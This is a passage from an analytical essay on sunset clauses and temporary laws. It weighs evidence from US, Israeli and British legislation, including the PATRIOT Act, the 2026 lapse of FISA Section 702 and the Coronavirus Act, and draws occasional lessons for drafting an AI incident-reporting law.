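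In the office's 2022 report, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, about 44% of the expired authorizations had lapsed more than ten years earlier. The National Endowment for the Arts' authorization ran out in the 1990s, but it received $207 million in a recent budget, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*. The union, which campaigns for lower government spending, also lists the FBI and NASA among its "zombie programs".

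That label exaggerates the legal problem. When an authorization of appropriations expires, Congress's guidance to itself about money lapses, but the law that created the agency and the agency's powers normally remain. A missed date also doesn't prove that nobody has reviewed the programme, because committees look at budgets every year and sometimes change policy through spending bills. One such bill in 1998 contained 27 legislative provisions on subjects from fisheries to children's privacy online.

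House and Senate rules allow members to object to spending that lacks a current authorization. But the rules are enforced only if a member objects, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that Congress has often suspended or waived them. Once the spending bill becomes law, the agency can spend the money as usual.

An expiry date gives legislators little reason to act if the agency can keep operating past it. Reauthorizing the FBI would take up scarce committee time and invite fights over surveillance and policing, and the FBI carries on if they do nothing. Anyone who wants to change the agency's powers still has to build a majority from scratch, as they would if there were no expiry date.

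A bill by Representative Kat Cammack would penalize inaction by cutting the funding of unauthorized programmes over three years and then ending it. But legislators would probably not let the FBI close because they had missed a deadline. They could pass a short extension without reviewing anything, or exempt the agency in the next spending bill. A small programme with few defenders might disappear because nobody found time to reauthorize it.

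The drafters of an AI law would also have to choose which parts expire. If Australia put an end date only on its new regulator's budget guidance, the duty to report incidents would continue with its original definitions, even if they were outdated. Parliament would have to revisit those definitions only if the duty itself expired.

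## What sunset clauses do to votes, renewals and results

A sunset clause on a law itself is harder to ignore than an expired authorization of appropriations, because it ends the law's duties and powers too. That could affect the first vote on a bill, the later vote on renewal and what the law achieves. Researchers have studied all three, mostly in the United States and Israel.

### Whether an expiry date helps a bill pass

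Politicians often add a sunset clause to win over doubters, as they did with the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. Opponents get a second chance to fight the law, which ends if the legislature deadlocks over renewal. Supporters lose some certainty, but they may expect people who come to rely on the law to help them renew it. If the clause wins more votes from opponents than it loses from supporters, a temporary bill should pass more easily than a permanent version.

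Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009. About 31% had a time limit. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that 13% of the time-limited bills became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones.

This gap could understate the effect of sunset clauses if sponsors add them to bills they expect to fail. It could overstate the effect if time limits are common in routine bills that would pass easily anyway, such as short extensions of existing programmes.

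To deal with this, Fagan and Bilgel used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences whether a sponsor includes a sunset clause but has no other connection with whether the bill passes. Researchers can then estimate the clause's effect from that influence alone. They chose the number of children a legislator has. They estimate that a sunset clause raises the chance of passage by an average of "sixty percent", and by about 20% for the bills that had one.

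These estimates would make little sense as percentage points, the unit economists usually use for them. Only 13% of the bills with time limits passed, so removing the limits could not have lowered their chances by 20 points. A 60-point rise for the average bill would mean Congress passing well over half of the bills its members introduce. If the figures are relative increases instead, the clause raised the chances of the bills that had one by 20%, from about 11% to 13%, which is believable but much less impressive.

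The instrument, the number of children a legislator has, is also doubtful. Parents may care more about the distant future and so prefer permanent laws. But the number of children is also likely to vary with age, religion and party, which can affect a bill's chances in other ways. For example, older members often have more seniority, and the majority party gets more of its bills through. Fagan's thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, finds that older legislators prefer permanent laws when the bills come from certain committees. Controlling for age and party would help, but legislators with four children probably also differ from those with none in unmeasured ways. The thesis says that the 1,025 bills give the theory only "qualified support".

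Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passes many more temporary laws. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?* ("The Finest Hour of Temporary Provisions?"), compared government bills in nine successive parliaments from 1988 to 2018. On average, 86.9% of the bills with temporary provisions passed, compared with 67.3% of all government bills. Temporary bills did better in all nine parliaments, by almost 37 percentage points in one. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit call this only a circumstantial link because they did not rule out other explanations. For instance, ministers might use temporary provisions mainly for urgent business that few members want to block.

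Members' statements in committee are more direct evidence, though the examples are selected. Moshe Gafni called a ban on family reunification with Palestinians from the occupied territories improper as a permanent law but accepted it as a temporary one. Yitzhak Levy, who chaired a committee considering a bill on the detention of security suspects, said he might have treated some clauses differently if the law had not been temporary. His remark supports Gersen's concern that legislators would examine temporary laws less carefully.

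Israeli ministers also use expiry dates to settle disputes among themselves. In 2006, the transport minister wanted an independent road safety authority, while many colleagues wanted to keep the work inside the ministry. They compromised on a five-year trial. In another case, the finance and welfare ministries could not agree on a bill on electronically tagging prisoners and proposed a three-year law instead. Gafni's committee refused and threatened to block the bill. By Gafni's account, the ministries then reached agreement in two and a half days, after failing to do so for eight months.

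The second case shows that an easy temporary compromise can let politicians avoid settling a question they could settle. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit argue in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* that legislatures should not pass temporary laws merely to overcome opposition.

### A randomised test with 1,639 Americans

Underhill and Ayres assigned sunset clauses at random, which avoided the question of who chooses them. In autumn 2019, they recruited 1,639 American adults online, who each read about one proposed law. The law aimed either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It took a liberal, conservative or neutral approach. For example, the liberal overdose law legalised places where people could take drugs under medical supervision, while the conservative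 one increased the penalties for possession.

Some participants read a version without an expiry date. Others read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or that it would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

Overall, neither type of sunset clause made people significantly more supportive. Underhill and Ayres chose a sample large enough to detect a 4% difference, so they would probably have noticed a large general effect. But every version of the law, including the permanent one, came with a study of whether it worked. A sunset clause might matter more to people who would otherwise expect no evaluation.

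Either type of sunset clause made participants think Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law. The ordinary sunset also made them more confident that the law would work, but the one that depended on certification did not.

Support rose only for the conservative laws, mostly because liberals became more willing to accept them. Conservatives made no similar shift toward the liberal laws, and Underhill and Ayres call this one-sided compromise a "sucker" effect. They argue that if legislators behaved the same way, frequent use of sunset clauses would gradually make American law more conservative.

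That conclusion needs much stronger evidence. Underhill and Ayres had predicted that both sides would respond equally, and they looked for explanations only after seeing the results. They ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the groups of liberals and conservatives were each smaller than the full sample the study was planned around. When they split the liberals by strength of opinion, only the middle group responded significantly, and only to the sunset that depended on certification. Both laws also pursued goals that liberals cared about more than conservatives did, so liberals may have been more eager to try something. Underhill and Ayres suggest repeating the test with conservative goals such as border security.

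A sunset clause could help a bill pass even if it leaves average support unchanged. A bill that is three votes short needs only three members to change their minds, provided its existing supporters still vote for it. Party leaders can usually persuade them to do so, even if some dislike the expiry date. This is one reason surveys of the public may miss an effect that matters in a parliament.

### Why renewal is easier than adoption

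*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments on both the adoption and the renewal of such measures, conducted with Jewish Israelis in 2016. All three concerned a proposal to let the Israel Security Agency use physical means when interrogating Jewish citizens in terrorism cases.

In the first experiment, 1,206 people read either that the policy was new or that it had already been in force for some time. Of those who read that it was new, 59.2% approved it, while 74.8% of those who read that it was already in force wanted to extend it. Support for extending it was similar whether it had been in force for six months (72.8%) or five years (75.8%).

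Motsenok and colleagues attribute the gap to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is already in place. People fear the unknown and tend to weigh what they might lose by leaving a familiar arrangement more heavily than what they might gain. A sunset clause is supposed to make those who want to keep a law justify it, but status quo bias may lead legislators to regard the law as normal and its expiry as the change that needs justifying.

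Preferring an existing policy can be reasonable, however. Participants had no information about whether the policy had worked, and some may have assumed that officials would propose extending it only if it had. But if this assumption were the main reason for the gap, five years of operation should have reassured people more than six months, and there was no significant difference between the two.

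The experiments give weaker evidence that an expiry date helps a new measure win approval. When participants considered only one version, they approved temporary and permanent measures at similar rates. In the first experiment, 60.2% of those considering a temporary policy approved it, compared with 55.0% of those considering a permanent one, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of 241. In the second, with 402 participants, the figures were 53.3% and 52.6%.

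In both experiments, about 11% of people who had rejected the policy accepted a shorter-term version when the researchers offered one. In the second experiment, that was about ten people, or 5% of those who answered both questions. Motsenok and colleagues say that a shift of 11% of votes could decide whether a controversial policy passes, but their figure is a share of opponents, which is a smaller share of all votes.

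The shorter version also lost some support. Roughly three in ten of the people who had approved the policy outright rejected a six-month version, which ended up with only 43.2% in favour. They may have been expressing a preference for a permanent policy. In a parliament, most of them would presumably take a temporary law over no law.

The third experiment gave 395 people a list of options. They could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods. This time the temporary options were the most popular:

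| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reject the policy | 38.7% |
| Approve it for a limited time | 43.8% |
| Approve it permanently | 17.5% |

Most people who chose a temporary period took the shortest one offered, whatever its length. When the list started at six months, 12.6% chose a year, compared with 32.5% when it started at a year. A government that wants a three-year law might get it more easily by making three years the shortest option.

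Together, these results suggest how a legislature could end up with a law that most of its members initially opposed. Suppose that 48 out of 100 legislators support a permanent law, and that 11% of the other 52, or about six, will accept a temporary one. The law passes with 54 votes. If being in force then raises support by 15 points, the law gets 69 votes at renewal. However, no participant went through both stages, so the experiments do not show the whole sequence.

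The sample was close to representative of Jewish Israelis, but not of legislators. Members of parliament are pressed by party leaders to vote a particular way and hear from lobbyists on both sides. They also remember earlier temporary laws, which might make them more sceptical when a minister promises that a measure is temporary. Motsenok and colleagues point to other studies in which professionals were as prone to psychological biases as ordinary people. Status quo bias may well affect legislators too, but its effect could be small when the party has already decided how they will vote. The policy was also extreme, so people might react differently to a milder one, such as a reporting duty for AI companies.

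Motsenok and colleagues suggest counteracting the bias by requiring a larger majority for an extension, or by making the legislature repeat the full legislative process. Either remedy would make bad laws easier to end, but it would also make good laws easier to end, which was Coffee's objection to sunsets in financial regulation. These remedies make more sense for a law that restricts people's rights than for one that restrains a well-organised industry.

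### Most Israeli temporary laws do end

Bar-Siman-Tov reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that most of the temporary laws in a study of the Knesset expired. Such laws have also become more common in Israel, rising from 3.49% of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Many scholars have assumed that temporary laws seldom expire, as would be the case if legislators were as attached to existing measures as the survey participants. According to Fagan's thesis, American legislatures did rubber-stamp most of the early sunset laws when they came up for renewal.

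A temporary law can expire without the legislature having tested and rejected it. Some temporary laws deal with a single event, and others fill a gap until a permanent law is ready. In 2001, for example, the Knesset passed one so that religious students could go on deferring military service while it worked on a lasting arrangement. When a law like that expires, the policy may continue under another law. So the high rate of expiry shows that temporary laws can end, but it does not show that legislators use the expiry date to get rid of bad ones.

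The study also found little connection between temporary laws and learning. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit closely read 68 temporary laws, which they do not claim are representative. Only 12 were meant as experiments. Almost 87% of the 68 had no clause requiring an evaluation, and half of the 12 experimental laws also lacked one. One of these set up a trial of voluntary national service for men. The explanatory notes included a promise that research would accompany the trial, but the law only gave ministers a power to extend it.

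Gersen's case for temporary laws depends on legislators knowing more at the expiry date than at the start. Time alone may bring some information, but probably no one will have measured a law's effects unless it was their job. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, that Knesset members sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate on extending a law. That leaves them no time to check it, or to write a better law before the old one expires.

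Israel's 1999 law on human cloning is a better model for a technology that is still developing. It banned certain genetic interventions for five years and had an expert committee follow the science and report to the health minister every year. The Knesset extended the ban several times, and in 2016 it used one extension to correct the law. The chair of the Knesset's science committee said at the time that there was no knowing how long the correction would have taken under a permanent law. That is one politician's impression, but the expiry date addressed the problem of drift by bringing the subject back to parliament without a crisis.

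Poor drafting can make an expiry date ineffective. Of the 68 laws, 22 did not simply set their expiry by a date or a number of years. For instance, a 1964 law on registering public housing has no separate expiry clause. Its definition of "public housing" covers only buildings that the state started by a certain date, and the Knesset has kept moving that date. The law was apparently still in force in 2018.

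The effect of a sunset clause also depends on who can extend it. Kotler Hadari describes a temporary rule that lets Israeli security guards take their guns home after work. The public security minister could extend it without a vote in the Knesset, and ministers did so repeatedly for five years. Campaigners blamed such guns for killings of women by relatives and complained that nobody was collecting data on the rule's effects. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2020, one judge asked the government's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" If a minister can extend a rule alone, its supporters don't have to win a second vote, and the expiry date is little more than a reminder to renew it.

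Some legislatures write expiry dates that they do not expect to take effect. The American tax cuts of 2017 officially cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost $2.2 trillion if many of them had not been due to expire by the end of 2025. Budget watchdogs said at the time that Congress would probably extend the cuts, and in 2025 it made most of them permanent.

Supporters of temporary laws argue that such dates make budgeting more honest, because Congress sees the cost again at each renewal. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunsets lack this benefit and harm the political process. The tax cuts fit that criticism, since their expiry dates made an expensive policy look cheaper when Congress first voted on it. This is less of a danger for AI laws, which usually cost governments much less than tax cuts. But a minister could misuse a sunset clause in a similar way,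 by answering every objection to a badly drafted AI bill with a promise that it will expire.

### State reviews of agencies

American states have used sunset clauses more systematically, to decide whether whole agencies should continue. Colorado started the first such programme in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, says that these programmes typically combine a threat of termination with a framework for reviewing past performance. The threat forces legislators to act, and the review is meant to guide their decision. Romano's proposal for financial laws has a similar structure.

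According to a study by the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose for the Mercatus Center, sunset reviews take place every four to 12 years, depending on the state. Reviewers recommend closing an agency, changing it or leaving it alone. Legislators usually keep the agency, often with changes. The center's summary of the study describes the reviews as a bargaining tool, because a governor's officials have more reason to listen to legislators who could let their agency expire.

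That would make the number of closures a poor measure of success, because a threat can work without being carried out. But it only works if the agency believes it, and an agency that has seen legislators renew every other agency has little reason to. A high renewal rate could therefore reflect either effective pressure or rubber-stamping, and researchers need to look at the changes legislators made to tell the two apart.

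Twelve states had given up their reviews by 1990. According to a survey by Richard Kearney, which Underhill and Ayres cite, they did so because reviews took a lot of time and money, attracted intense lobbying and little public participation, and led to fewer closures than legislators had hoped.

Texas kept its programme, and its Sunset Advisory Commission publishes estimates of how much money its reviews have saved. These estimates need careful reading because the commission is assessing its own work. Legislators might have merged or closed some of the same agencies through ordinary budget decisions, in which case the reviews did not cause those savings. Cutting an agency also saves money whether or not its work was useful. To judge the programme, a researcher would need to know what Texas would have spent without it and what the public lost from the cuts.

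### An implausibly large economic gain

Jones and Quandt attempted a broader test in 2025, estimating how sunset programmes affected the size of states' economies. They found that agency reviews raised output per person by roughly 27% to 60% over time, according to *New Research*, a summary by the Cicero Institute, an American advocacy group.

They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in output in states that adopted sunset reviews and subtracts the change over the same period in states that did not. The result is the effect of the reviews, but only if output in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

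Even the low end of the range, a gain of 27%, is hard to believe. Over 20 years, a state would have to grow about 1.2 percentage points faster every year than a similar state without reviews. Yet the reviews left most agencies in place. The 12 states that abandoned their programmes would also have given up a very large economic gain, apparently without realising it. Quandt's explanation is that reviews "clean house" by moving resources away from low-value agencies and rules, which happens once and early on. Such agencies and rules seem very unlikely to have been holding back a quarter of a state's output.

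Other differences between the two groups of states are a more likely explanation. Most adopters started their reviews within a few years of 1976, when changes in oil prices and the decline of older industries helped some states and hurt others. Only 14 states had no programme by 1982, which leaves few for comparison. The estimated gain also shrinks when the analysis leaves out poorly matched states, as one would expect if much of it came from these other differences.

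Jones and Quandt also studied states where individual regulations, rather than agencies, expire. Since 1991, new regulations in Tennessee have lapsed within a year unless further action extends them. Jones and Quandt compared the state with a "synthetic" Tennessee, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before 1991. By this measure, the real Tennessee gained about $3,000 of output per person, or 6% to 8% if output is between $40,000 and $50,000 per person.

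This is more believable than 27%, but it is the result for a single state. A large factory opening in Tennessee around the same time would have had the same effect on the comparison. The estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's programme was too recent to judge. Among several states, one may well do unusually well by chance. Total output is also a crude measure for a safety law, since a rule that prevents a rare disaster may appear only as a cost until the year the disaster would have happened.

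### Making expiry depend on evidence

Most temporary laws lapse or continue without an evaluation. A conditional sunset, which lets a law survive only if an evaluation finds that it has worked, might solve this problem. Such a clause may also appeal to both sides when they disagree about whether a law will work, because each side expects the evaluation to confirm its prediction.

Conditional sunsets are still rare, so there is little evidence from actual laws. Congress has more often made other legal changes depend on an official finding. For example, the 2010 law ending the ban on openly gay soldiers took effect only after a review by the Department of Defense.

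In Underhill and Ayres' experiment, the conditional sunset was no more popular than the ordinary one. They had expected it to attract people who cared about the law's goal, since a law that worked would be less likely to expire. Only the ordinary sunset raised people's overall confidence that the law would be effective. The case for conditional sunsets therefore has to be that they lead to better decisions at the expiry date, not that they make laws easier to pass.

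Underhill and Ayres distinguish two versions. In one, a favourable evaluation only allows the legislature to renew the law, so supporters still need a majority. In the other, a favourable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. The second version protects an effective law from a deadlocked legislature or a determined lobby, but it gives the evaluator a great deal of power. In the experiment, the evaluator was the health department, which might have an interest in declaring its own programme a success.

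Even an evaluation done honestly can miss a real effect. To see how much this matters, suppose that evaluations in the earlier illustrative model approve 80% of sound laws and 5% of flawed ones, and that their verdicts take effect automatically. As before, 60% of hurried laws are sound and produce a benefit of 10 a month, the rest do 5 a month of harm, and legislators correct a quarter of the flawed ones.

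Compared with a permanent law, this conditional sunset gains 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 5, or about 1.4 a month, by ending flawed laws. It loses 0.6 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.2 a month, by ending sound ones, so it is slightly better than having no expiry date. But if one evaluation in ten is never finished and the law lapses in those cases too, the loss rises to about 1.7 a month and the permanent law is better. Half of the experimental laws in the Israeli sample did not require an evaluation, so the real share of missing evaluations may be higher than one in ten.

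Drafters can reverse the default so that the law continues unless an evaluation finds that it has failed. This protects good laws when a study is missing or inconclusive, but it gives officials who want to keep a bad law a reason to delay the study or make it too small to find anything. An independent evaluator with its own budget and a right to the necessary data would reduce that risk under either default.

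The condition for renewal also has to measure the right thing. If Australia's AI reporting law expired unless recorded incidents fell, its success might cause it to expire, because the count will rise when companies start reporting honestly. A better condition might be that the regulator learns of serious incidents sooner than it would have without the law. To show that, the evaluator would need to know how long incidents stayed hidden before the law took effect, so parliament would have to order that data to be collected before the reporting duty began.

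## Emergency powers with expiry dates: terrorism, surveillance and the pandemic

In the Israeli experiments, people were more willing to extend an interrogation power than to adopt it. Emergency laws show whether legislators do the same. After an attack or an outbreak, a government asks for powers that would normally meet strong resistance, and the legislature often grants them quickly, with an expiry date meant to ensure a review in calmer times.

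| Law | From final bill to law | First expiry | Main changes at renewal | What ended or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act 2001 (surveillance) | 3 days | 4 years | Most powers made permanent in 2006 | A leak and an expiry date in 2015, deadlock in 2020 |
| UK detention of foreign terrorism suspects, 2001 | 32 days | 15 months | None | A court ruling in 2004 |
| US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act 2002 | 13 months | 3 years | Less generous from 2005 | Nothing: Congress has kept renewing it |
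| Section 702, 2008 (US surveillance of foreigners) | 21 days | 4½ years | Tighter rules on FBI searches in 2024 | Deadlock in 2026 |
| UK Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 | 3 days | 2½ years | Replaced by a permanent law | Expiry in 2016, court rulings |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | 6 days | 2 years, with votes every six months | Ministers dropped some powers early | Expiry in 2022 |

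The second column understates how long two of the American laws took, because Congress had already debated earlier versions. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argued for about a year over what became section 702.

### The sunset paradox

Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that expiry dates on counterterrorism laws help to entrench the mistakes they were supposed to limit. Legislators who worry about a harsh bill ask for a sunset clause, then let the bill pass once they have it. But the president dominates counterterrorism policy and will usually want to keep the powers, so the later vote seldom corrects anything. Legal scholars John Finn and John Ip have raised similar doubts about whether renewal brings the promised debate.

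It is hard to show that an expiry date got any of these laws passed. The Senate approved the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, so it would almost certainly have passed without one. A House committee had also unanimously approved a milder draft with an even earlier expiry date, so members could have had both milder powers and an expiry date. That weakens the argument, which Berman could make, that the expiry date made members accept harsher powers.

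*Temporary COVID laws* (2025), Bar-Siman-Tov's study of Israeli legislation during the pandemic, approaches the question more systematically by comparing how often and how quickly temporary and permanent bills pass. Speed is hard to interpret because a pandemic makes bills both urgent and temporary, so a fair test would compare equally urgent bills with and without an expiry date. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit found pre-pandemic examples of Israeli governments using temporary laws to evade scrutiny by parliament, the media and the courts, which is closer to what Berman describes.

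In one Israeli case, the courts did more to limit surveillance than the expiry date did. In April 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the security service could keep tracking infected people's phones only if the Knesset passed a law allowing it. The Knesset passed a temporary law in July and later extended it. In March 2021, the court restricted the tracking.

### Seven renewals and a leak

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. About half of the act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005.

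Senators blocked the first renewal bill in December 2005, on the day the *New York Times* revealed a secret programme of warrantless wiretapping. Congress then passed short extensions before agreeing on a text in March 2006. The final law gave people who received a section 215 order a clearer right to challenge it in court, and set new expiry dates for sections 206 and 215. But it made the other 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, so they would remain in force unless a later Congress repealed them.

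Most members of Congress then voted on section 215 of the Patriot Act without knowing its main use. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. Members could read a classified description, but many never did, and in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to all members. Senator Ron Wyden warned that year that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. Congress extended the section for another four years.

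Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the agency's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013. Two years later Congress ended it with the USA Freedom Act. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that the reform needed both the leak and the expiry date, and notes that Congress had renewed section 215 seven times before the reform.

The sequence of votes supports this. Seven earlier expiry dates, without a leak, had changed little. In November 2014, well over a year after the leak but with expiry still six months away, a reform bill failed in the Senate. A later version passed on 2 June 2015, a day after the powers lapsed. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* similarly argues that without a deadline, Congress might have kept debating and left the programme intact.

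However, other things besides the expiry date had changed since November. Republicans had taken control of the Senate, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court had ruled that section 215 never authorised bulk collection. That case depended on the leak, because the plaintiffs used a leaked order to show that the NSA was collecting their records.

The USA Freedom Act also revived the expired powers until December 2019. Congress then extended them to 15 March 2020, when they lapsed again, this time for much longer and perhaps for good. The House had passed a renewal with some reforms on 11 March. The Senate approved a 77-day extension without reforms, but EFF (2020), a digital rights group, reported that the House had left town without voting on it. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House's bill by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended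 FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders cancelled the vote. The powers were still lapsed a year later, when Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, set out the consequences for Congress.

The powers ended because the two chambers and the president never agreed on the same text, even though large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep them in some form. Under a permanent law, the same disagreement would have left the powers in force.

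The lapse was also less complete than it looked. As the Congressional Research Service (2020) had explained beforehand, grandfather clauses let the FBI keep using the expired powers in investigations that had already begun. In 2019 the NSA had shut down the phone records programme that replaced bulk collection, so the best-known use of section 215 had ended before the lapse.

### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

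Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. A special intelligence court approves the procedures once a year. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant.

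Congress renewed the power in 2012 and 2018 with few changes, much as Berman would predict. The 2024 renewal changed more. After reports of improper FBI searches, the House voted on an amendment requiring a warrant, which failed on a 212–212 tie. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law, but it also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance.

The FBI searched for Americans' data 119,383 times in 2022 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The 2024 law cannot explain all of that drop, because the FBI had tightened its own rules before the law passed. It may have done so partly because it knew a renewal vote was coming. If so, the expiry date affected the FBI's behavior in a way that counting amendments would miss.

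The 2024 renewal lasted only two years. In April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month extension, and Congress passed a short one to 30 April instead. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026), but it stalled in the Senate. The next day, hours before the deadline, Congress passed a second short extension, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. On 11 June the House rejected an extension to 2 July, and the power lapsed the next day.

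This dispute was only partly about surveillance, because an expiry date gives leverage to anyone whose support is needed for renewal, whatever they want in return. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes a group of Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement, and Democrats who refused to support renewal because Trump had made Bill Pulte, a political ally, the temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Five days after the lapse, Trump made renewal conditional on an unrelated elections bill.

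Legislators also lacked a public account of how the programme was working. The intelligence court issued an opinion on 17 March 2026, which the government gave to Congress in classified form. Leading senators asked for a declassified version to inform the debate, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). By early December the government had still not published the court's order.

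The lapse of Section 702 has changed little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, so collection can continue until March 2027. Nobody has tested this in court since the lapse, but in 2008 the intelligence court upheld similar wording in an earlier law. Once the orders expire, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target works for a foreign power.

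The transition clause prevented a sudden gap in intelligence, but it also removed most of the pressure on Congress to decide. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, before the lapse, the government had said more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relied on section 702. Roll Call found that Congress had moved on to other business by mid-July. An AI law could have the same problem if it expired but left a regulator's existing orders in force.

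A president may also try to continue surveillance without the statute. Six days before the expiry date, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

Congress may yet renew the power with little debate. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November supporters from both parties wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, as it did for a short extension in December 2023. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an effort to finish before newly elected members arrive, some of whom would probably demand reforms. More than 25 civil society groups have objected. If the plan works, the final vote will fit the sunset paradox, although the year of failed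 bills before it does not.

### Three British powers

In December 2001 Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign nationals suspected of terrorism, without trial or time limit, if the government could not deport them. The power needed renewal after 15 months and then every year.

Here the legislators had good information. The act had set up a committee of senior politicians to review it, and in December 2003 the committee called on the government to replace the detention power urgently. Ministers disagreed, and three months later Parliament renewed the power for another year. The American votes on section 215 suggest that renewal fails as a check when members don't know how a power works, but this vote suggests that knowing may not be enough if the government has a majority and still wants the power.

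A ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed the government's mind. In December 2004 the judges ruled by eight to one that the power breached human rights law. They found it disproportionate, and discriminatory because it did not apply to British suspects who posed a similar threat. British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the power stayed in force. But it was due to expire in mid-March 2005, and to keep it ministers would have had to ask Parliament to renew a law that the court had just condemned.

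They instead replaced it with "control orders", which could impose curfews and electronic tags on suspects of any nationality. The bill became law in 17 days, just before the old power ran out. The expiry date therefore helped to end one hurried law but also led to another. Control orders also needed yearly renewal, which Parliament granted every time until a new government replaced them in 2011.

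The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 came closest to the theory that a temporary law buys time. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. In July the British government rushed the act through Parliament to preserve the practice until the end of 2016. The act also required the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation to examine the whole subject.

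The review appeared in June 2015, 18 months before the expiry date. The government then published a draft bill, a committee of both Houses took evidence on it, and the final bill spent almost nine months in Parliament. The resulting Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had received far more scrutiny than the act it replaced. The delay did not limit surveillance, however, because the new act kept the retention power and extended it to records of the internet services people use.

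Judges again did more to narrow the power. Ten days before the 2014 act expired, the EU court ruled that member states could not require companies to keep everyone's communications records. A British court later applied similar reasoning to the retention rules in the new act, and the government changed them in 2018.

The Coronavirus Act 2020 required the most frequent votes, with the House of Commons deciding every six months whether the temporary provisions should continue. It approved them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count that October. MPs could not use these votes to keep the useful provisions and end the others.

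That mattered because the act let police detain people who might be infectious, and prosecutors reviewing the early cases found that every charge under this power was wrong. MPs could have known this at the first vote, but ministers kept the power until late 2021.

The votes also did not cover the restrictions that affected most people. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns in England mainly through regulations under a 1984 public health act, so ending the Coronavirus Act would not have lifted them. If a legislature puts an expiry date on one statute, the government may still be able to do much the same under another.

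Most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022. By then ministers no longer wanted them, so the expiry date may only have saved Parliament from having to repeal them. That is still useful, since governments rarely give scarce parliamentary time to abolishing powers they have stopped using.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Gersen's main case from after September 11 is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies against their own losses, stopped covering terrorism after the attacks. Property owners then struggled to get insurance, and the government warned that construction would suffer. Through the Act, Congress agreed to pay part of insurers' losses from any attack in the next three years.

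The law took so long to pass that the market had already started to recover. Gersen concedes that this weakens the case for temporary laws as a guard against panic, because ordinary delay in Congress may have the same effect. He cites the PATRIOT Act as a counterexample.

The insurance act also did little to make lobbyists more candid, although they knew they would have to seek a renewal. They told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, but said little about the years insurers had spent asking for similar federal help with natural disasters. At the first renewal, in 2005, Congress kept the scheme but required larger losses before the government would pay. Gersen calls the overall record "somewhat mixed", which seems fair, since the renewal adjusted the policy but the temporary scheme is now more than 20 years old.

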